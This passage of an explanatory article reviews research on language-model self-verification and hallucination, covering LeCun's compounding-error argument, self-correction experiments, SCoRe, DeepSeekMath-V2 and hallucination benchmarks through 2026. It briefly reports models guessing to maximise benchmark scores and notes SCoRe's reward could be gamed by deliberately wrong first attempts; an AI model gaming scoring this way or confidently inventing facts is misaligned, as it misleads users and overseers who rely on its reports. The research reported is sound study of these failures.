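- A second trained checker, like the one Cobbe and colleagues built, is a separate model.
- Outside feedback, such as a computer program failing a test, gives the model information it did not have when it answered.
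- Confidence in a fact depends on what the model has learned. Rereading an answer can expose a faulty calculation but can't supply a date the model never learned.

A checker can fail by approving a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one. The early experiments found both kinds of mistake.

### The compounding-error argument

LeCun argued that a system that writes one token at a time is bound to go wrong in long answers. He spoke at a debate on 24 March 2023, listed in New York University's *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023), and he made the argument in talks from that year on. The slides for LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, set it out as follows:

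1. Each new token has some probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers.
2. An answer of *n* tokens is correct only if no token does so.
3. The probability of a correct answer is therefore (1 − *e*)^*n*.
4. However small *e* is, this falls exponentially as *n* grows.

If *e* is 0.01, an answer of 1,000 tokens has about a 0.004% chance of being correct. Better training can lower *e*, but the chance still becomes tiny when answers are long enough. With *e* at 0.001, it is 37% at 1,000 tokens and about 0.004% at 10,000. LeCun concluded that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

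The algebra is correct, so the argument depends on its premises. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three: every token has the same error rate, errors are independent of one another, and the model never recovers from an error. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* shows that he later wrote this assumption into the formula.

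Whether errors at different tokens are independent matters a lot. Suppose nine answers in ten contain no errors and the tenth has errors in 10% of its tokens. The average error rate is 1% per token, but 90% of the answers are correct.

The premise that errors are permanent matters even more. If a model makes an error on 1% of tokens but repairs 99% of those errors, only one token in 10,000 leaves a lasting error, and a 1,000-token answer is correct about 90% of the time. That chance still falls with length, to 37% at 10,000 tokens, because the calculation assumes the model never repairs an error it missed the first time. Miranda suggests testing a different mathematical model, in which a text is either on track or off track and can return to the track at any step. If the text goes off track with probability *e* per step and returns with probability *r*, the chance of being on track settles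 at *r*/(*e* + *r*). With *e* at 0.01 and *r* at 0.1, it settles at 91%, however long the text is.

Written reasoning gives a model room to make such repairs. In the discussion of *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant pointed out that a model can write down a wrong estimate, revise it and end with the right answer, so the chance of error can go down as the text gets longer. The accuracy of DeepSeek's R1-Zero later rose during training even as its solutions grew much longer. Under the formula, this is possible only if *e* fell by a larger factor than the length of the solutions grew.

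Reasoning models write one token at a time, as GPT-3 did, so if they can repair their errors, the claim that only a major redesign could help was wrong. LeCun still considers language models a dead end, Brown University (2026) reported in April. The next question is whether models can find their own mistakes.

### Early experiments

Evidence from 2022 gave mild support to the idea that scale would help models check their own answers. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models on human examples to summarize one aspect of a text, criticize the summary and rewrite it. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game, and the rewrite named the game, Minecraft. Among five models of increasing capability, the stronger ones wrote more helpful critiques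 of their own summaries, even though those summaries had fewer obvious flaws. Rewriting improved the larger models' summaries but did little or nothing for the smaller models' summaries.

This result came from scale and a new method together, since every model had learned from human-written critiques. The five models also had different pretraining data, so size was not the only difference between them. The trend was less clear on artificial tasks such as adding six-digit numbers, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to consider the trend fundamental. They also found signs that models could recognize a poor summary but not explain what was wrong with it, and this gap did not shrink with scale.

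General-purpose models without such training did worse. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. The results on GSM8K, the set of grade-school math problems, were:

| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
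| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction because the experimenters used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%. When they didn't use the correct answers, the models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

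A very accurate model has little to gain from reviewing all its answers. Before review, 4.5% of GPT-4's answers were wrong. If a review makes just 5% of the right answers wrong, the model loses 4.8 points of accuracy, more than it could gain by fixing every mistake.

The smaller declines are uncertain, since all the models except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions. The declines also depended on the wording of the request. One wording left GPT-4 Turbo within half a point of its starting score, but none produced a gain. A majority vote among independent answers worked better. With nine responses per question, voting brought GPT-3.5 to 88.2%, while a debate among copies of the model reached 83.0%.

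*GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested the same idea on graph coloring, the task of assigning colors to the points of a network so that no two linked points share one. A program can check every answer exactly. GPT-4 solved 16 of 100 problems in one attempt, but only one when it reviewed its own answers for up to 15 rounds. It had produced a correct coloring at some point in 40 of the problems but never judged one correct, usually because it reported links that did not exist.

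A follow-up paper, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), added other problems, including the Game of 24, which asks for an arithmetic expression that combines four given numbers into 24. The next table compares GPT-4's results on 100 problems of each kind with its accuracy in reviewing a separate set of prepared answers. The third column shows its results when a program checked each attempt exactly and reported the first error to GPT-4.

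| Problem | One attempt | GPT-4 reviews | Program reviews | Right answers GPT-4 rejected | Wrong answers GPT-4 approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 21% | 10% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 96% | 7% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 15% | 19% |
| Blocksworld with misleading names | 4% | 0% | 8% | 97% | under 1% |

The main fault therefore varied by task. In graph coloring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct answers. In ordinary Blocksworld, it judged answers passably, and self-review helped somewhat, though much less than the program did.

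False approvals do more harm in a loop than these percentages suggest. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) reports a separate Blocksworld test in which GPT-4 had approved 38 of the 45 invalid plans it ended with, or 84%. This is probably so much higher than 19% because the loop stopped as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan. If a reviewer approves 19% of invalid plans at random and the model keeps proposing invalid ones, the reviewer will approve at least one within 15 rounds about 95% of the time.

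The group also found that detailed criticism was often unnecessary. GPT-4 solved 42% of the Game of 24 problems and 44% of the graph colorings when it was asked the same question up to 25 times and a program picked out any correct answer. GPT-4 often produced a correct answer but could not identify it.

### Training models to correct themselves

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to train a model directly to correct its own answers. They started with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had the same weakness. It solved 52.6% of 500 difficult math problems on its first attempt, but only 41.4% after it was told to look for errors and rewrite its solution.

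Showing the model examples of successful corrections hardly helped. It learned to fix the mistakes in the examples but not the different mistakes it made after training. It also learned to give its best answer first and then leave it alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning on two attempts ended in the same habit, because on the training problems a good first answer with no correction earns as much as a successful correction. The researchers' method, SCoRe, has two stages to prevent this:

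1. Reward the model for the second attempt only, and penalize it if its first attempts drift away from those of the original model. The first attempts then still contain mistakes to fix.
2. Reward both attempts, and add a bonus of α(*r*₂ − *r*₁) to the second. Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant.

If α is 2, for example, the model gets 3 points for a wrong answer followed by a right one, 2 for two right answers, 0 for two wrong answers, and −1 for a right answer followed by a wrong one. The model could exploit this by getting the first attempt wrong on purpose. It showed little sign of doing so, since its first attempts were right 60.0% of the time, compared with 61.8% after training on single attempts.

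| | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Right turned wrong | Wrong turned right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 1.4% | 5.8% |

Kumar and colleagues report that training improved self-correction by 15.6 points. Before training, a second attempt lowered the model's score by 11.2 points, and afterward it raised the score by 4.4. Of the improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from repairing more wrong ones. The trained model still repaired only about one in seven of its wrong first attempts. A second attempt helped more on computer code, adding 12.2 points after training, compared with 3.0 before. The model's size did not change, so this gain came from a new method.

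SCoRe's model corrects itself when someone asks it to try again. Reasoning models correct themselves while still working on the answer, and R1-Zero learned to do this from a reward for correct final answers. *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can learn from examples to backtrack. A small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had to find a path through a network while seeing only the links from its current position. One copy was trained only on successful paths. Another was also trained on failed paths, each marked with the point to return to, and its success rate was 72.7 percentage points higher. With a larger model on Blocksworld, the gain was 13 points.

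This is good evidence that ordinary training examples leave out a useful skill, since people rarely write down their dead ends. It is weaker evidence of self-verification, because dead ends in the network are obvious. The model had to learn where to go back to, but it didn't have to learn to spot subtle mistakes.

### A model that grades its own proofs

Proofs are a harder test because a correct conclusion can follow from faulty reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, observed that models trained on final answers often called invalid proofs valid. Their own proof-writing model also tended to declare its work correct when a separate checker could easily find the flaws. They trained the two skills together:

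1. Mathematicians scored sample proofs 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors and 0 for fatal ones.
2. A verifier learned to predict these scores, with a reward of 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s* is the expert's score and *s*′ the verifier's.
3. A verifier can give the right score for invented reasons, so a second model learned to judge whether the flaws it named were real. Including this judgment in the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96.
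4. The prover, which began as a copy of the verifier, learned to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. Its reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the score for the assessment.
5. The improved prover's new proofs became harder training cases for the verifier, and the cycle began again.

A prover scores 1 if it writes a perfect proof and recognizes it as perfect. If it writes a worthless proof, it scores 0.24 for correctly explaining the flaws and 0 for calling the proof perfect. The prover therefore scores higher by admitting errors, and much higher by fixing them first.

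For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs, assessed each one 64 times and rewrote the best, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 assessments. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. When it did not fully solve a problem, it typically identified the real flaws in its proof, which GPT-4 had failed to do for graph colorings.

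The model built by Shao and colleagues verifies itself in the strict sense when it answers, since it both writes and assesses the proofs. However, it learned to do this from expert scores and a separate verifier, so the gain depended on a new training signal. Shao and colleagues did not compare models of different sizes, so their results don't show how much a large base model contributed.

Sixty-four assessments also offer less protection than they seem to, because all of them come from the same model, and a flaw that it cannot recognize will pass every time. If each assessment missed a flaw 90% of the time and the misses were independent, a flawed proof would pass all 64 only about 0.1% of the time. LeCun's formula is too pessimistic partly because it assumes independent errors, and the same assumption would make this check look too reliable.

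### Whether the ability was already there

Models may have had the ability to find their own errors without using it. Tsui (2025) tested this in *Self-Correction Bench* by putting the same mistake, such as "1 + 1 is 3", either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, which the model then continued. The "blind spot" is 1 minus the ratio of the model's accuracy after its own apparent error to its accuracy after the user's. For example, a model that corrects 80% of users' errors and 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%.

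Fourteen open models without reasoning training had an average blind spot of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced it by 89.3% without any training. With its reasoning mode off, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 11.7% of the time after its own apparent error and 86.8% of the time after "Wait". With its reasoning mode on, it scored 84.3%.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Most examples in standard instruction-tuning collections contain no words that signal reconsideration, such as "wait" or "however", because people prefer polished answers. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama on only 5,306 such examples cut its blind spot by 76%.

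The same study includes two sizes of Llama before and after training on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. Averaged over the three sets of problems, their blind spots were:

| | Before | After training on R1's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 90% | 21% |
| 70 billion parameters | 49% | 1% |

Size alone reduced the blind spot by 41 points and the new training data alone by 69. Together they reduced it by 89, so the two effects overlap. The size effect is approximate because the two Llamas came from slightly different releases, but the small model with the new data still did better than the large one without it.

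In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the written reasoning of several open models and found that even models without training in long reasoning often corrected them. This supports the view that the ability to self-correct was latent, and they suggest that reasoning training strengthens a trait models already have.

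Tsui's result doesn't show that prompting alone caused the self-correction failures of 2023. Every answer in Tsui's test is wrong, so any prompt that makes a model reconsider will look good. Huang and colleagues also asked models to reconsider right answers, and the models changed many of them to wrong ones. A word like "Wait" prompts a second look but gives the model no information about which answers need one. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the mistakes a model makes. When Tsui collected models' real errors and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. The rest may come from missing knowledge, which a reminder can't supply.

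### Errors that models still miss

Reasoning models now have little or no blind spot for planted errors, but they still submit work that would fail a careful check. In the planning tests by Armony and colleagues, for example, most of GPT-6 Sol's plans for pointing satellites followed the rules but missed the goal. The model could have found most of these failures by working through its plan and comparing the final state with the goal.

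Where an exact checker exists, it avoids this problem. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and its checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The checker therefore does not have the blind spots of the model that wrote the proof. As Miranda points out, a model can use the checker's result to try again, which removes the premise that errors are permanent. Lean also makes rare successes useful, because it can pick out the one valid proof among hundreds of attempts.

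Lean checks only what someone has written in its formal language. It can't check whether a formal statement matches the question a person meant to ask, and it doesn't work on business plans or medical summaries. DeepSeekMath-V2 can assess proofs written in ordinary language, but it can approve incorrect ones.

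## Hallucination

When asked about a fact they had not learned, the language models of 2022 usually made up an answer instead of replying that they did not know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). Each chatbot gave a different title, university and year, and none of the titles was right.

People use the word "hallucination" for three failures with different causes:

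- False claims about the world, such as the dissertation titles.
- Claims that a supplied document does not support. If a summary adds a detail that its source lacks, this is a fault even when the detail happens to be true.
- Wrong reasoning, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

Researchers disagree about whether errors such as miscounting letters are hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues include them, citing DeepSeek-V3, which repeatedly answered that "DEEPSEEK" has two or three Ds. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) excludes them because they depend on a different ability. Excluding them makes the remedies easier to compare. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 counts the letters correctly by spelling out the word, but this method can't supply a dissertation title that the model hasn't learned.

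### Why one number is not enough

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

Accuracy alone is misleading, because o4-mini scores slightly higher despite giving almost three times as many wrong answers. The error rate alone is also misleading, because a model that never answers makes no errors. Readers therefore need the accuracy, error and abstention rates together.

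Published "hallucination rates" also divide by different things. GPT-5-thinking-mini's wrong answers amount to 26% of all questions, 54% of the answers it gave, and 33% of the questions it failed to get right. For o4-mini the figures are 75%, 76% and 99%. The last version shows how a model behaves when it does not know, and it splits the error rate into two factors:

share of wrong answers = share of questions not answered correctly × share of those on which the model gives a wrong answer

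For GPT-5-thinking-mini, this is 78% × 33% = 26%. A developer can therefore reduce errors by teaching a model more facts or by getting it to guess less often.

### Evidence from 2021 and 2022

The best-known evidence against scale came from Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 wrote that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and the largest promised seven years of bad luck. People judged the answers:

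| GPT-3 parameters | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

Lin and colleagues use the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that are common in the training text. A model that predicts text better will repeat them more reliably, because the training objective rewards doing so.

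The trend is weaker than the first column suggests. "No comment" counts as true, so the small models scored well partly by giving uninformative answers. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose with size at first and then stayed flat. The researchers had also discarded questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which lowered its score. But the smallest model still beat the largest on the 380 questions they had not filtered, and another model family showed the same decline. When the researchers changed a few words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. Repeating misconceptions was therefore a real problem that grew with model size.

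Larger models had scored worse than smaller ones on TruthfulQA, but this reversed after Anthropic and OpenAI trained their models to be helpful and honest, and after DeepMind pretrained Gopher on more carefully filtered text. The improvement with size was still slow. Extending a straight line through the results for OpenAI's tuned models gave a model with 10²⁰ parameters a score of only 48% on a multiple-choice version, against 95% for people. Lin and colleagues expected faster progress than this line implied, and recommended tuning over scaling alone.

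Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested the calibration of Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a 70% probability are right. Calibration improved with size on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. In this format, larger models did not do worse even on TruthfulQA.

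Larger models were also better at judging their own answers. Answers that a model rated as probably true were right more often than its answers overall, and this gap widened with model size. The probabilities that models gave for their answers being true were well calibrated only when the prompt contained worked examples. Without them, the probabilities stayed close to 50%.

The researchers then trained the models to predict from a question alone whether they would get it right. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the largest model scored 0.86 on new trivia questions after training on trivia. It also did well on arithmetic without training on arithmetic questions, but scored only 0.61 on story completion. Larger models had a usable signal of whether they would answer correctly, but they still needed a method for using that signal to say "I don't know".

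Training with human feedback, a new method, reduced hallucination. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. On tasks that should use only the supplied text, such as summaries, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It still invented facts and often answered questions with false premises as if the premises were true.

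### Why pretraining produces invented facts

Kalai and colleagues explained in September 2025 why some invention is unavoidable in a base model, even if its training text contains no errors. Let *V* be the set of plausible true statements and *E* the set of plausible false ones. The argument compares writing true statements with recognizing them:

1. Make a quiz. Half of its items are true statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are false statements picked at random from *E*.
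2. Use the language model to take the quiz. Label a statement true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of false statements, and label it false otherwise.
3. Some wrong labels accept a false statement. Each accepted statement has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so if the quiz-taker accepts 10% of the false statements, the model writes false statements at least 10% of the time.
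4. Other wrong labels reject a true statement. Suppose that 10% of the training text consists of true statements to which the model gives a low probability. A calibrated model also spends about 10% of its output on low-probability statements, give or take a discrepancy δ. True statements can fill at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that share, and false ones must fill the rest.
5. Each half of the quiz contributes half of the wrong labels, so adding the two parts gives:

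error rate ≥ 2 × (share of wrong labels) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny. Nothing else about a person predicts the date, so the model can do no better than chance on the quiz for people whose birthdays it has never seen. It gets half of the labels wrong, which means nearly every date it writes for these people is wrong.

Birthdays that appear only once in a training text can be used to estimate how often a model will encounter people whose birthdays it has never seen. If 20% of the birthday mentions in the text are the only mention of that person's birthday, then about 20% of new mentions from the same source would concern someone whose birthday the text never gave. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. A calibrated base model writes about such people as often as its sources do, and has to invent the date. A model can memorize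 a birthday it has seen once, so the single mentions matter here as an estimate of what it has never seen.

The exact bound subtracts small corrections from the single-mention rate. With a billion training examples and a hypothetical rate of 20%, base models must get at least 19% of birthdays wrong, less δ. The bound holds for any training algorithm, so it also applies to a larger network trained on the same text. OpenAI contrasts these errors with spelling errors, which disappear with scale because spelling follows patterns.

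The argument depends on δ being small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If a model gave its high-probability statements too much or too little total weight, rescaling their probabilities would lower the loss, so training pushes δ toward zero. This fits OpenAI's finding that the base GPT-4 model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning.

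### What the bound leaves open

A finished product can avoid hallucination despite the bound. A program that looks up a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. This is consistent with the bound because the program does not imitate the distribution of its training text, so its δ is large. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. An earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), noted that later training reduces hallucinations but worsens calibration.

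*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. The proof counts any mismatch between the model's output and the correct one as hallucination. That presumably includes "I don't know", so the proof has little bearing on whether a model can avoid false statements by abstaining.

Later training could teach models to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues also had to explain why models still guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns zero. A model gets the best expected score by always guessing, even when asked for a birthday it has a 1 in 365 chance of getting right. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers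 this way and one gave some credit for admitting uncertainty.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, while a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. With *t* at 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering, so it should abstain. At 95%, it would average 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer.

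The incentive is real, but its size is unknown, because Kalai and colleagues did not compare models trained under different scoring rules. Developers also choose their own training rewards and need not copy a public benchmark's scoring. A comparison of two small OpenAI models suggests how much those choices matter. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer half the questions, and its accuracy was 2 percentage points lower than o4-mini's, while its error rate was 49 points lower.

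### Search

A model that can look up a fact does not need to have memorized it. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and Fan and colleagues consider the test nearly solved for models with search.

They built HalluHard to be more difficult. It has 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two further questions in the same conversation. The model must cite a source for every factual claim. An automatic judge then finds the source, reads its full text where it can, and counts a claim as hallucinated if the source does not exist or does not support it. For programming, the judge marks a whole response as hallucinated if it uses an invented package or function. The results for two models were:

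| Topic | GPT-5.2 thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, but did not lower the rate for GPT-5.2 on law or for Opus 4.5 on programming. On research questions, search cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims that cited a wrong or nonexistent source from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share whose content the cited source did not support from 83.9% to 29.5%. Models often could not open the papers they found, because many were available only as PDF files.

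These rates are much higher than a user would see in ordinary conversation, since the researchers chose obscure topics and counted a claim as false if one detail was wrong. The judge is also imperfect. It agreed with human reviewers on 87.9% of decisions about content, while the two reviewers agreed with each other on 92.5%. On LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics, the error rate of models in the GPT-5 family fell to about 1% without search.

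Search also doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model graded only on right answers still scores best by making something up when the search finds nothing. Mistakes can also persist through a conversation, because the model rereads its earlier answers. In HalluHard, between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer turned up again later in the conversation.

### Abstention and reasoning

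Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about invented artworks and papers, and about real but obscure ones. The models often declined to answer questions about the invented works but tended to guess about the obscure ones. A real but obscure paper probably leaves enough of a trace in the training text to suggest an answer, but not enough to get it right.

Reasoning reduces hallucination in some models but not others. In HalluHard, turning it on lowered the average hallucination rate from 71.8% to 64.8% for GPT-5 and from 58.8% to 53.8% for GPT-5.2, but DeepSeek's model did no better with it. More reasoning did not always lower the rate further. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of its claims with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with a lot. Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting. Models that reason more also write longer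 answers with more claims, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

In 2025, OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 made up answers about people more often than the earlier o1. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both right and wrong. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can encourage this, because a lucky guess earns the same reward as an answer the model knows, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Other work cited by Fan and colleagues found that such training can make models less willing to refuse unanswerable questions. Reasoning can therefore increase or reduce hallucination, depending on what the developer rewards.

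### Results in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures knowledge and guessing together. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics and are hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Models have no search or other tools and are told in the prompt that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and the hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right.

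When the test appeared in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8, and only three of 36 models scored above zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a score of 13 for Google's new model soon afterward. The later leaders come from the company's own leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, as it stood in April and September 2026, and from its current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*:

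| Date | Best net score | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025, at launch | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) | 39% (Grok 4 and GPT-5) |
| April 2026 | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 57% (GPT-5.5) |
| September 2026 | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Late 2026, version 1.1 | 67 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The last row is therefore not strictly comparable with the others and probably understates the progress.

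Much of this gain came from greater knowledge. Fable 5.2's net score of 67 and accuracy of 79% imply that it answered 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right, even though its instructions were to abstain when unsure. GPT-5.5's April figures imply that it answered 37% of the questions wrongly, a hallucination rate of 86%.

Other models guess far less. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate on the current leaderboard, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that can hold little knowledge, is next at 8%. In September, the similarly small MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. These results fit OpenAI's point that recognizing its limits can be easier for a small model. A model with no knowledge of Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while one with a little has to work out how confident it is.

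### Whether larger models hallucinate less

Within a family of models that a developer trains in similar ways, the larger ones hallucinate less. In HalluHard, without search, the averages fell with each step up in size:

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.1% (nano) | 75.9% (mini) | 71.8% |
| Claude 4.5 | 79.5% (Haiku) | 65.6% (Sonnet) | 60.0% (Opus) |

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the sizes or training details of these models, so the comparison only roughly controls for method. A larger model probably does better here mainly because it has learned more. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested when it launched its test that Grok 4's lead in accuracy might come from its reported 3 trillion parameters.

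Size has much less effect on what a model does when it lacks the answer. *Bigger models are not the way*, a June 2026 post on the programmer's blog arrowtsx.dev, copied hallucination rates from the AA-Omniscience leaderboard. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, had a rate of 94%, while GLM-5.2, with less than half as many parameters, had a rate of 28%. The two models come from different developers, so training could easily explain the gap, but they show that size alone does not stop a model from guessing. Jackson and colleagues found that models with high scores on general tests did not reliably have low hallucination rates. Fan and colleagues cite a study in which larger models hallucinated less when they had to give an answer, but not necessarily when the right response was to refuse.

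A model's error rate depends on the share of questions it cannot answer and on how often it admits ignorance on those questions. Scale reduces that share, at least for facts that the training text repeats, while admitting ignorance depends mostly on how the developer trained the model. Kadavath and colleagues' results suggest that a larger model has a better internal signal for learning to admit ignorance, but nobody has published the four scores needed to measure this interaction between scale and training.

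### Promises and the objection that "this isn't fixable"

In June 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience in India that hallucination would be in "a much, much better place" in a year and a half to two years, and that by then "we won't still talk about these" (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will*). The first part of his forecast was partly right, since errors on well-documented topics had become much rarer by June 2025, when the two years ended. The second part was wrong, since OpenAI was still calling hallucinations a fundamental challenge for all large language models in September 2025.

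The same month as Altman's talk, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". According to Crovitz in *AI gets accurate*, Marcus offered to bet $25,000 against this, then reported that under Suleyman's definition, a model could still be wrong 20% of the time. By the ordinary meaning of "largely eliminated", the prediction failed. Under the 20% definition, the result depends on the test. GPT-5 with search passed easily on SimpleQA in 2025, but Opus 4.5 with search still got 30% of its claims wrong on HalluHard. On AA-Omniscience, Claude 4.1 Opus answered about 31% of the questions wrongly at the end of 2025, and Fable 5.2 answered 12% wrongly about a year later.

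Raza Habib, who ran the AI startup Humanloop, said in April 2024 that hallucination would be solvable "within a year". His reasoning, reported in *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* (Royle, 2024), was that base models are well calibrated and training on human preferences undoes this, so developers only have to preserve the base model's calibration. A year later, the problem was still unsolved. In May 2025, Kalai's team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

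Habib was right that base models are calibrated and that later training damages this, but preserving calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination. The bound in Kalai and colleagues' paper applies to base models because they are calibrated. A calibrated model may give each of many dates a small probability, but it still outputs one of them when it has to answer. Developers also have to train it to abstain when its confidence is low.

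Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, disagreed in O'Brien's article, saying "This isn't fixable." She called the problem inherent in the mismatch between the technology and its proposed uses, and argued that when a model's text is correct, "that is by chance". Her claim about chance does not fit the evidence. Larger models' confidence tracks how often they are right, and Fable 5.2 could not answer 79% of expert questions correctly by chance.

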